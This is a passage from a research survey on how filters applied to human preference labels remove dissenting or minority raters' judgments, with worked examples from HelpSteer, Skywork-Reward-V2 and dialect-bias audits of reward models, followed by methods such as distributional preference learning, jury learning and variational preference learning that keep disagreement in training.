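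A filter of this kind might work at first and then go wrong. Suppose a majority group with 80% of raters and a minority group with 20% agree on 70% of items and disagree on the rest. A majority rater then agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 94% of the time, a minority rater 76% and a random clicker 50%. The filter therefore removes random clickers first, but once they are gone, the next raters it removes are from the minority.

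Most of the real spammers, however, did not answer at random. Their answers were usually spread much like those of genuine raters, and the spammers who did stand out tended to repeat one answer. Fleisig and colleagues simulated both random answering and repeating one answer. All three scores were good at finding spammers who answered at random. When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa never did better than doing nothing, because such spammers agree with the majority fairly often.

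MACE detected all of these fixed spammers on DICES because it can learn that a rater answers "no" to every item. It failed on the worker survey because most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always chose that answer appeared to be right nearly every time.

In preference data, developers can shuffle the order of the two answers, which makes a rater who always clicks the left one easy to spot. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it is harder to spot. If most people prefer longer answers, that rater will get a higher agreement score than someone who reads carefully and prefers shorter ones.

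The audit is good evidence that these filters remove people with unusual opinions. It does not show which communities those people come from, because it did not sort the removed raters by gender, ethnicity or any other background.

### Whose judgment sets the standard

The standard used to judge raters can determine which ones look unreliable. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for people who rate how harmful content is. The score can compare a rater's judgments with those of either trained raters who follow written guidelines or the other raters in the crowd.

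The score combines two measures. The first is high if the items a rater marks as more severe are more likely to be violations by the chosen standard. The second is high if the rater's marks separate violations from acceptable items.

In a hypothetical crowd, 80% of raters find one half of the items harmful and the other half harmless, and the remaining 20% think the reverse. A minority rater gives high marks to items that only about a fifth of the other raters call harmful, and low marks to items that about four-fifths of them do. This rater scores 0 on the first measure, its lowest value, when compared with the whole crowd, but gets a perfect score when compared with their own group.

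Mishra and colleagues note that low values on both measures indicate a perception of harm that differs from the standard, and that users must interpret the score in light of the standard they chose. They suggest using the score to select responsive raters from different demographic groups. This would keep each group in the pool. But if the crowd is the standard, the selection favors the members of each group who think most like everyone else, so a group could keep a retained weight of 1 and still lose its distinctive labels.

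Scoring raters against their own group avoids this problem but requires more labels. In simulations with 10% spam, Ivey and colleagues needed five labels per item to recover a 30% minority's views with 92% accuracy, and more than 15 to reach the same accuracy for a 10% minority. On real data, their method predicted each group's labels better than the alternatives for politeness, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that opinions about offensiveness in that dataset did not differ along the demographic groups it recorded.

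### What disputed labels contain

Audits of raters don't show what the disputed labels are about. *Diverging Preferences* lists ten categories of causes for disagreement, and a pair of responses can fall into several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
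| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The share of errors in the last row does not measure how careless raters were. The text of the two answers can't show whether a rater clicked by accident, so a researcher reading the pair tends to find a sensible reason for the disagreement even if there was none. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

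The table also suggests what a filter would remove. Most of the disputes concern length, format and other matters of taste. Disputes about refusals are more likely to reflect annotators' values, and they are common only in MultiPref.

Reward models cannot identify the pairs that raters dispute, because they give similar reward gaps to disputed and undisputed pairs. When Zhang and colleagues compared strongly disputed pairs with pairs that raters agreed on, the disputed pair had the smaller gap only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A sincere dissenting label on a disputed pair will therefore tend to have about the same loss as a mistaken label on an undisputed one, so a filter based on reward gaps has little basis for distinguishing them.

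Replacing the reward model with a language model as judge does not help much. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers were refusals and only one stated flatly that the model could not comply, the judge preferred the other answer 71% of the time.

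These figures suggest that a developer who removes every label such a judge disputes, as some of the methods in PrefCleanBench do, will mostly remove the choices of raters who wanted a refusal or a plainer refusal. The preference for compliance was even stronger in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive and found 21 on which some answers complied and others refused. The benchmark's judge preferred compliance on all 21. A different judge might favor refusals, but a developer would have to test it to find out.

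### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues disagree, arguing that many labels express no stable preference for a filter to silence. They counted a conflict whenever one rater scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. By this count, 20% of the comparable pairs in PRISM conflicted, as did 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts.

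Some of those conflicts are reasonable. Of the 136 in PRISM, 70 involved the same prompt but answers that were not identical. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in substance. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. After reading the pairs closely, the researchers classed 11.6% of the PluriHarms comparisons as strongly inconsistent.

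Even so, on the three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 17% of the comparisons showed a change of more than 30 points.

The labels that least reflect real attitudes also seem to matter least for minority values. Of the 25 cases in PRISM that Ghafouri and colleagues classed as non-attitudes, 18 were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and the other seven were questions of fact. None of the four cases that touched on values were classed as non-attitudes. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case, but it also fits common sense, since few people have deep convictions about greetings.

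Their finding that removing inconsistent raters reverses 18.6% of harm verdicts uses a different measure. No rater in PluriHarms saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

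They used only themes in which the rater had scored at least five prompts. A value well below 1 means the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. A value near 1 means the theme makes no difference, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Filtering by this ratio can penalize careful judgment. For example, two raters' scores might have an overall variance of 900. On five privacy prompts of increasing severity, the first rater gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 1,000 and a ratio of 1.1. The second gives 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, for a ratio of 0.02. The filter would remove the first rater, who told the prompts apart.

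Filtering out the less consistent half of the raters would also raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points if every rater counted equally, because the more consistent half scored harm about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. Another possible reason is that a strict rater who scores a whole theme close to 100 has little room to vary within it. Either way, the filter mostly removes lenient raters, and leniency about what a model may discuss can be a sincerely held value.

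To see how filtering raters would change verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

The study found little sign that the filter removes some groups more than others. In a statistical model of 97 raters, race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, and no difference was significant at the 5% level. But raters differed little from one another overall, so a small gap between groups could still matter. The gap between women and men was 0.044, about half the typical spread between individual raters. If that estimate were exact and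 the pool were half female, a cut at the median would remove about 59% of the women and 41% of the men. The gap may be due to chance, and the study does not report how many people from each group the filter removed.

A filter can test whether raters disagree with themselves or, separately, whether they disagree with others. The table shows how four raters would do on two-option prompts that split a large pool 80/20.

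| Rater | Matches a random colleague | Gives the same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds the majority's view | 80% | 100% |
| Always holds the minority's view | 20% | 100% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the usual favorite without reading | 80% | 100% |

On these prompts, an agreement score ranks the sincere minority rater below the random clicker. Asking both raters the same questions again separates them correctly. Neither test identifies the rater in the last row; finding that rater requires timing or attention checks.

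Retesting raters is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If raters must match their earlier answers on at least 15 of 20 repeats, someone clicking at random would pass 2% of the time. A rater who misclicks on one item in 20 would fail about 1% of the time, whether they side with the majority or the minority.

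A retest is less fair to people with weak preferences. Someone who chooses A three times out of four will match their earlier answer 62.5% of the time, and would fail this test about four times in five. Ghafouri and colleagues consider training on such a preference defensible, so a strict pass mark would discard labels they regard as usable.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Some disagreement arises only because raters have to choose one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that constraint in a study of 20 Malaysians and 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and government. For each prompt, three participants saw three AI-written answers and could accept as many as they liked.

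On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. A method that keeps only one answer per prompt would discard the others. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about office communication, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business norms. Such a method would have discarded the second answer.

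Chua and colleagues studied aggregation and did not score raters or downweight anyone's labels. The answers they describe as lost had majority support. On 44 prompts, the leading answers tied.

The figure of 85 prompts may also reflect participants' willingness to accept most answers rather than different outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 86 of the 107 prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The study could not test whether ethnic or regional groups differed, because it randomly assigned three people to each prompt.

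The study is more informative about what a forced choice hides. Each participant accepted or rejected each of three answers, which gives three pairs per participant and 963 in total. In 503 of these pairs (52%), the participant had accepted both answers or rejected both. A standard preference task would still have required the participant to choose one. Some of those choices would have reflected a slight preference and others a guess, and removing them would do the rater little harm. But the data would not distinguish them from the choices of someone who found the other answer unacceptable.

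## Filtering in released datasets and bias in finished reward models

Released datasets show how developers filter preference data by agreement between raters. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three computer science PhD students wrote the criteria for judging answers, and all three labeled each pair by them. The researchers discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

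These pairs are used only to test reward models, so the filter removed no training data, but the test excludes every pair on which the students' preferences conflicted. Values also affect judgments less when the criteria are written down, because someone who dislikes short answers can still tell which of two answers is shorter. A conflict here is therefore more likely to come from a vague criterion or a mistake than from different values.

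### The three closest ratings

The chip company NVIDIA applied a similar filter to training data in its HelpSteer datasets. For the second, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 raters in the United States through the vendor Scale AI. Three people scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three scores closest to each other. If those still differed by more than 2 points, it dropped the prompt and both answers, which removed about 10% of the samples.

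The vendor also removed annotations from raters it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Together, the filters excluded about half of all annotations. Keeping only the three closest scores and dropping disputed samples could have removed at most a fifth of annotations, so most of the loss came from other checks. The team acknowledges that raters can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and says it chose the 2-point limit to balance noise against the amount of data kept.

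The same raters also compared the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) again kept the three closest ratings and averaged them. It dropped 10% of the comparisons because the three ratings were more than 2 points apart, then 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero. This removed about 30% of the comparisons and left 7,118.

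The effect on a dissenting rater depends on how many people rated the pair:

| Ratings | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −2 | 2, 2, −2 | Dropped, because the ratings are 4 points apart |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Dropped, because the average rounds to 0 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the ratings are 4 points apart |
| 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | Kept as a unanimous preference for the second answer |

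A single dissenter among three raters can cause a pair to be removed from the data. If there are five raters, the data may keep no record of two dissenters, so the pair looks as clear as one on which everyone agreed.

These steps raised agreement between raters (kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878, which the team takes as a sign of reliable data. But with only two options, the three closest of five answers would always be identical, so even random answers would produce perfect agreement.

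For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited a much more varied pool of over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. They used the same rule for the three closest ratings, arguing that a wide spread suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. Their account of this step gives no figure for how much it removed. They also dropped any sample for which even one rater considered neither answer valid. Before rating began, they removed prompts and answers with harmful or biased content, so disputes about how to handle such requests had little chance to appear.

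The 40,476 samples that remained include 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. Ratings for these multilingual samples clustered around zero, while ratings for the other parts clustered around a clear preference for one answer. The researchers suggest that the two vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The researchers excluded samples with an average rating of zero from reward-model training, which probably removed a larger share of the multilingual data than of the rest.

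An agreement threshold can be stricter than it looks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical process in which three people judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. Suppose 20% of raters prefer response B over response A on a certain kind of prompt. In a majority vote among three random raters, B would win 10.4% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs would discard 48% of the pairs, and B would win just 1.5% of the rest.

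Some filters rely less on agreement between raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Ten people also repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days. They favored the same answer 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong and 59% if it had been slight, so the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. This kind of filter can keep someone who consistently disagrees with other raters, but it loses people's milder preferences.

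### Agreement with a model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered on a far larger scale, keeping 26 million of 40 million preference pairs. In the first stage, people and language models labeled about a million pairs. The second, automatic stage kept a pair if its label agreed with the team's best reward model, and language models judged the pairs that failed this check. Another check required the label to agree with a reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified.

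The team put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so the automatic stage did not act directly on human raters' choices. Most of the 14 million discarded labels therefore came from AI models, and the 35% discard rate is a poor measure of how many people had their choices discarded. Minority views are more at risk in the first stage, whose verified labels set the standard for everything else. Raters in that stage worked with guidelines for each pair that a language model had drafted and people had checked. On a question of values, such a guideline can determine which consideration matters before the rater chooses.

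The filtering improved average performance. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model, but adding filtered pairs did. The team also trained a version that included discarded pairs with their labels flipped. It averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the version without them, and it also improved on the benchmark of real human preferences. Yeh and Li, however, found that flipping labels usually did worse than removing the pairs. The results may differ because flipping an AI model's mistake does less harm than reversing a person's sincere choice. None of the benchmark results compare groups of people.

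Other researchers have recommended similar filters for public data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in open DPO datasets with a reward model's scores and found that the two disagreed on a noticeable share of examples in most kinds of task. The paper presents this as support for filtering by reward.

Developers also reuse each other's filtered data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that an earlier Skywork dataset includes data from HelpSteer2. That Skywork dataset was the starting point for Skywork-Reward-V2 and supplied 50,000 pairs for training the Omni-Reward models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. A view that HelpSteer2's filters removed would be missing from each later dataset unless another source contained it.

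### What leading developers disclose

Much less is public about the largest commercial models. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that Meta reported using over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million examples for Llama 3, the latter covering both preference modeling and another kind of training, but gave no further details. These totals don't show what any filter removed.

Companies have since become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) also listed data labor, the work of people who create and label data, as an area of widespread secrecy. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released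 no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating how much preference data these companies discard, or whose it is.

Companies can also collect preferences from their users, as OpenAI does when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. These votes are hard to check, because a company cannot easily ask users the same question again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then estimating each user's attentiveness, η, from

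chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often an attentive user would choose it. If μ is 0.7, someone who chooses the stronger model 70% of the time has an attentiveness of 1, and someone who chooses it half the time has an attentiveness of 0. The second person may be clicking at random or may really like the weaker model's style. Cai and Li's main analysis rules out the second explanation by assuming that μ is the same for everyone, though they suggest grouping users when this does not hold.

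### Reward models and African American English

Tests of finished reward models can reveal a bias even when the training data is secret. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also known as African American English. They used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and answers of 1,843 RewardBench items in this dialect. The models' average accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 78% to 74%. All 17 did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

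Small changes in wording sometimes reversed a model's choice. One model correctly preferred a refusal to the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the prompt was rewritten without "is" and the possessive, it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers in African American English. However, the rewritten text may have sounded artificial. In earlier tests of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of the output at only about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American English and two showed no significant preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, so they don't closely match a chatbot's answers.

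When the prompt was in African American English, every model scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the dialect. Some speakers may want this, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more clearly a fault, because it means the models pick the better answer less often.

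More recent results suggest that the bias is less uniform. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same problem in standard and African American English, each time followed by the same correct answer. The scores should have been equal, but eight models showed a significant difference. On average, the models favored standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for planning problems, though all the differences were small.

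*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that race and gender significantly predict the scores that image reward models give, and that these scores tend to favor dominant groups. It warns that using the models to select training data therefore filters the data by demographic group. However, some of the images it compared also differed in details such as earrings or background, which may have affected the scores.

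Mire and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a text filter of this kind would remove. If all labels are correct and the developer drops every pair on which the reward model disagrees with the label, the filter keeps 74% of the pairs in African American English and 78% of the others. The retained weight of a small group writing in the dialect is then about 0.95. The loss is modest and comes entirely from the wording of correctly labeled pairs.

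### Twenty-one models and 15,000 people

Finished language models also express a narrower range of values than people do. Zhang and Milli surveyed nationally representative samples totaling about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent opposite values and a balanced position.

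Most of the prompts concerned one of two scales from research on global values. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing personal autonomy ("self-expression"). The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on these scales.

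People in every country varied widely, with the average near the middle. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The comparison probably overstates how much more varied people are than models. The people chose from a menu designed to offer contrasting values, while the models wrote their default responses. Each person's score also rests on fewer prompts than a model's, so chance spreads people's scores more widely. But chance would not push all 21 models in the same direction.

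### Five ways to produce the same gap

None of these findings about finished models shows that quality-based weights caused the problem. In the running 80/20 example, a model that starts out favoring neither answer ends up writing B 20% of the time if β is 1 and all labels count equally. Suppose an audit finds a model that writes B only 5.9% of the time. At least five causes could produce exactly that figure:

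| Cause | How B could fall to 5.9% | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Each minority label has a weight of 0.25 | Weights, removed pairs and labels before flipping |
| Recruitment | Only one rater in 17 prefers B | Raters' backgrounds, for comparison with users' |
| Pooling | All labels count equally, but β is 0.5 | Every rater's label and the value of β |
| Pretraining | The starting model writes A four times as often as B | The starting model |
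| Answers that barely differ | The starting model writes A 16 times as often as B, and raters never compare the two | All the answers that raters saw |

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the base model affects a reward model's value biases. They trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with the same preference data and settings, then had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

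With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that was not enough for a third base model, Qwen. Filtering could therefore strengthen the base model's influence by leaving fewer pairs, regardless of whose labels it removes. These tests used one-word answers, so the effect on full replies may differ.

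Dialect bias can also begin before any preference training. Elle found that nine base models were worse at predicting text in African American English than the same content in standard English. They typically gave each successive word fragment only about 57% as much probability as in the standard English version. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of African American English in preference datasets may also partly explain their own results. Elle did not train any models, so it cannot show how much each stage contributes.

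Quality filters on pretraining text have removed writing by or about some minority groups. In both pretraining text and preference data, a sign of quality can also be a sign of who wrote the text or chose the answer. But a pretraining filter removes documents, so it can make a model worse at a dialect without discarding anyone's judgment of an answer. Christian and colleagues expect such filters to shape models' values more than developers have recognized, though they did not test one.

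Zhang and Milli tested whether answers that barely differ can hide raters' preferences. When models produced sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values and 30% one with survival values, so raters who hold those values often had no answer that reflected them. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods could barely learn the missing values from ordinary sets, even when 21 different models had written the answers, but did much better with the varied sets. No quality-based weights were involved, so the missing answers alone were enough to hide a preference.

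The choice of raters can also cause bias. HelpSteer2 used only US-based raters fluent in English, so views rare among them would have been scarce before any filtering.

### Records that would separate the causes

The most useful record for testing a quality rule is a list of every original label, with an anonymous rater code, the label's weight and the reason for any removal. Adding the rater's background or answers to a few questions about values would let researchers calculate each group's retained weight without training a model. They could also see whether the removed labels came from the same people dissenting on the same kinds of prompt. To measure the rule's effect on the finished model, they would also need the starting model and training settings to repeat the training with equal weights.

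Some developers already release part of this. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 because they had separate scores from three to five raters for each of about 12,000 pairs, more than the 10,681 prompts in the final dataset. Zhang and Milli's public dataset has grown to 233,319 comparisons and includes 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people each rated. Researchers could apply the HelpSteer rule or a reward-gap filter to those sets and count whose choices it removes.

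A record of removals would also help developers correct the cause of a disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest revising unclear questions and instructions and then collecting new ratings. If the disagreement disappears after the revision, the wording probably caused it.

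## Methods that keep disagreement in the training signal

A developer who cannot tell which dissenting labels are mistakes can keep them all and change what the model learns from them. A label preferring response B to response A then counts against A and also teaches the model that some people prefer B. The methods differ in what the finished model should do when people want different answers.

### Three aims

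*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism to aim for. Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question, either as a list or in one reply that combines them. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Steerable pluralism means giving the answer that fits a stated perspective, such as a culture, a value or a school of thought. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

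The table applies these aims to the running example of 80 raters who prefer A and 20 who prefer B, assuming users split the same way.

| Aim | What a majority user gets | What a dissenter gets |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled DPO, β = 1) | A 80% of the time | B 20% of the time |
| None (pooled DPO, β = 0.1) | A almost always | B almost never |
| Overton | A and B together | A and B together |
| Steerable | A | B, if the model knows their perspective |
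| Distributional | A 80% of the time | B 20% of the time |

Matching the population's views therefore gives dissenters no more than pooled training does when β is 1, but it keeps B's share at 20% instead of letting it shrink as training pushes harder towards high scores. A model can also match the population perfectly and still fail dissenters. If it wrote B for a quarter of majority users and for none of the dissenters, B would still make up 20% of its answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a similar example, in which a model swaps the views of two equally large groups and still matches the total exactly.

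Steering suits differences of taste, because a user who likes short answers can ask for them. When people disagree about values, a user who wants advice probably benefits most from seeing the range of views, while one who wants help writing a sermon may prefer a model that follows their own tradition. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before running it. Rare contexts in which raters agree need none of the three, if the context is clear from the prompt.

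### How pooled training counts votes

Keeping every label still leaves the question of how the model combines them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the basis of an 18th-century voting rule. For an answer a, the count is

Borda(a) = average over the other answers b of the share of raters who prefer a to b

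The proof uses the same balance that produces the 80/20 fit. Comparing a with another answer raises a's score in proportion to the share of raters who prefer a, and lowers it in proportion to the share the model predicts. Training converges when these two shares are equal on average, so the average predicted share for a matches its Borda count. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the answer with the higher Borda count also has the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

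With two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with more, the winner can depend on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose the 80 majority raters rank A first, a compromise answer C second and B last, while the 20 dissenters rank C first, B second and A last. A has a Borda count of 0.8 and C has 0.6. If the data also includes three paraphrases of B, A's count stays at 0.8. Every rater prefers C to all four versions of B, so C's count rises to (0.2 + 4)/5 = 0.84 and C wins, although 80% of raters prefer A to C.

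*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting, which can pass over an answer that beats every other one head to head. It also notes that voting theory assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless variations. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. In the example, counting the four versions of B as one would put A back in first place. The paraphrases helped the dissenters here but could hurt them with other answers.

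Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grants lowers the benefit to each of 80 students by 1 point and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20. The average gain is 3.2 points, yet 80% of the labels count against mentioning the grants. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

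### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning replaces each answer's single score with a range. In one version, an answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Training minimizes minus the logarithm of this probability, and dissenting labels keep their full weight. An 80/20 split requires the fraction in brackets to be 0.84. A lead of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 would fit, and so would a lead of 8.4 with a spread of 10, so the model needs comparisons with other answers to tell a mild disagreement from a deep one. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

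Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models were not given the instruction each rater had followed. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers and how much came from information missing from the model's input. In the version with fixed score levels, the answers explained 63% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 53% in the harmlessness data, but only 41% when the two were combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the hidden disagreement.

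A developer can also use the range to avoid answers that some raters strongly reject, by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range. In a test on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed score levels preferred it 32.1% of the time when it used average scores, and 13.4% when it used the bottom 1%. With the bottom 1%, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

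Scoring by the bottom 1% gives the dissenters in the running example a veto. Suppose A is worth 1 to the majority and −1 to the dissenters, B is the reverse, and a milder third answer is worth 0 to everyone. A has the highest average, 0.6, but A and B both score −1 at the bottom 1%, so the milder answer wins. Two raters in 100 would have the same veto, even if they had only misunderstood the instructions. The paper warns that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

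### Soft labels and juries

A simpler way to keep disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record the split among raters. For the running example, the soft label is 80% for A and 20% for B. Training on it gives the same result as training on all 100 labels with equal weight, so B's probability settles at 20%. Soft labels improve on majority voting, which would leave a single label for A. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce raters' votes to the majority's choice before training.

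A soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, address this with a classifier for toxic comments that predicts how each rater in the training data would label a new comment. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating and combines the results.

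The jury model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. Its average error in predicting the combined labels was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.41. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed their own juries, which had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors that the dataset implied. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

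The outcome for dissenters depends on how the jury's seats are assigned. When a 12-person jury decides by majority, B wins about 0.2% of the time if the jurors are drawn at random from the 100 raters, and every time if the developer reserves seven seats for people who share the dissenters' view. Jury learning makes the assignment of seats visible and can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. But the study covered ratings of comments, so it did not test whether a language model trained on jury verdicts serves minority users better.

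### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

A jury can include only people whose labels are in the training data, and most users of a chatbot have never labeled anything. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, propose a method that learns about new users from a handful of comparisons:

1. A neural network called an encoder reads several comparisons labeled by one person. It produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that represents the person's preferences.
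2. A reward model takes an answer together with a value of z drawn from that distribution, and scores the answer for that person.
3. Training minimizes the usual loss on the person's labels, plus a penalty for moving the distribution far from a common starting point.

For a new user, the system estimates z from a few of their choices, without retraining. Beyond ordinary preference data, the method requires only a record of which labels came from the same person.

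Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so one type of user can end up with scores on a much larger scale than another's. MaxMin-RLHF has a similar problem when it compares groups. Poddar and colleagues put all users' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 by replacing each score with a single-person Borda count, which is the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to the alternatives in the data.

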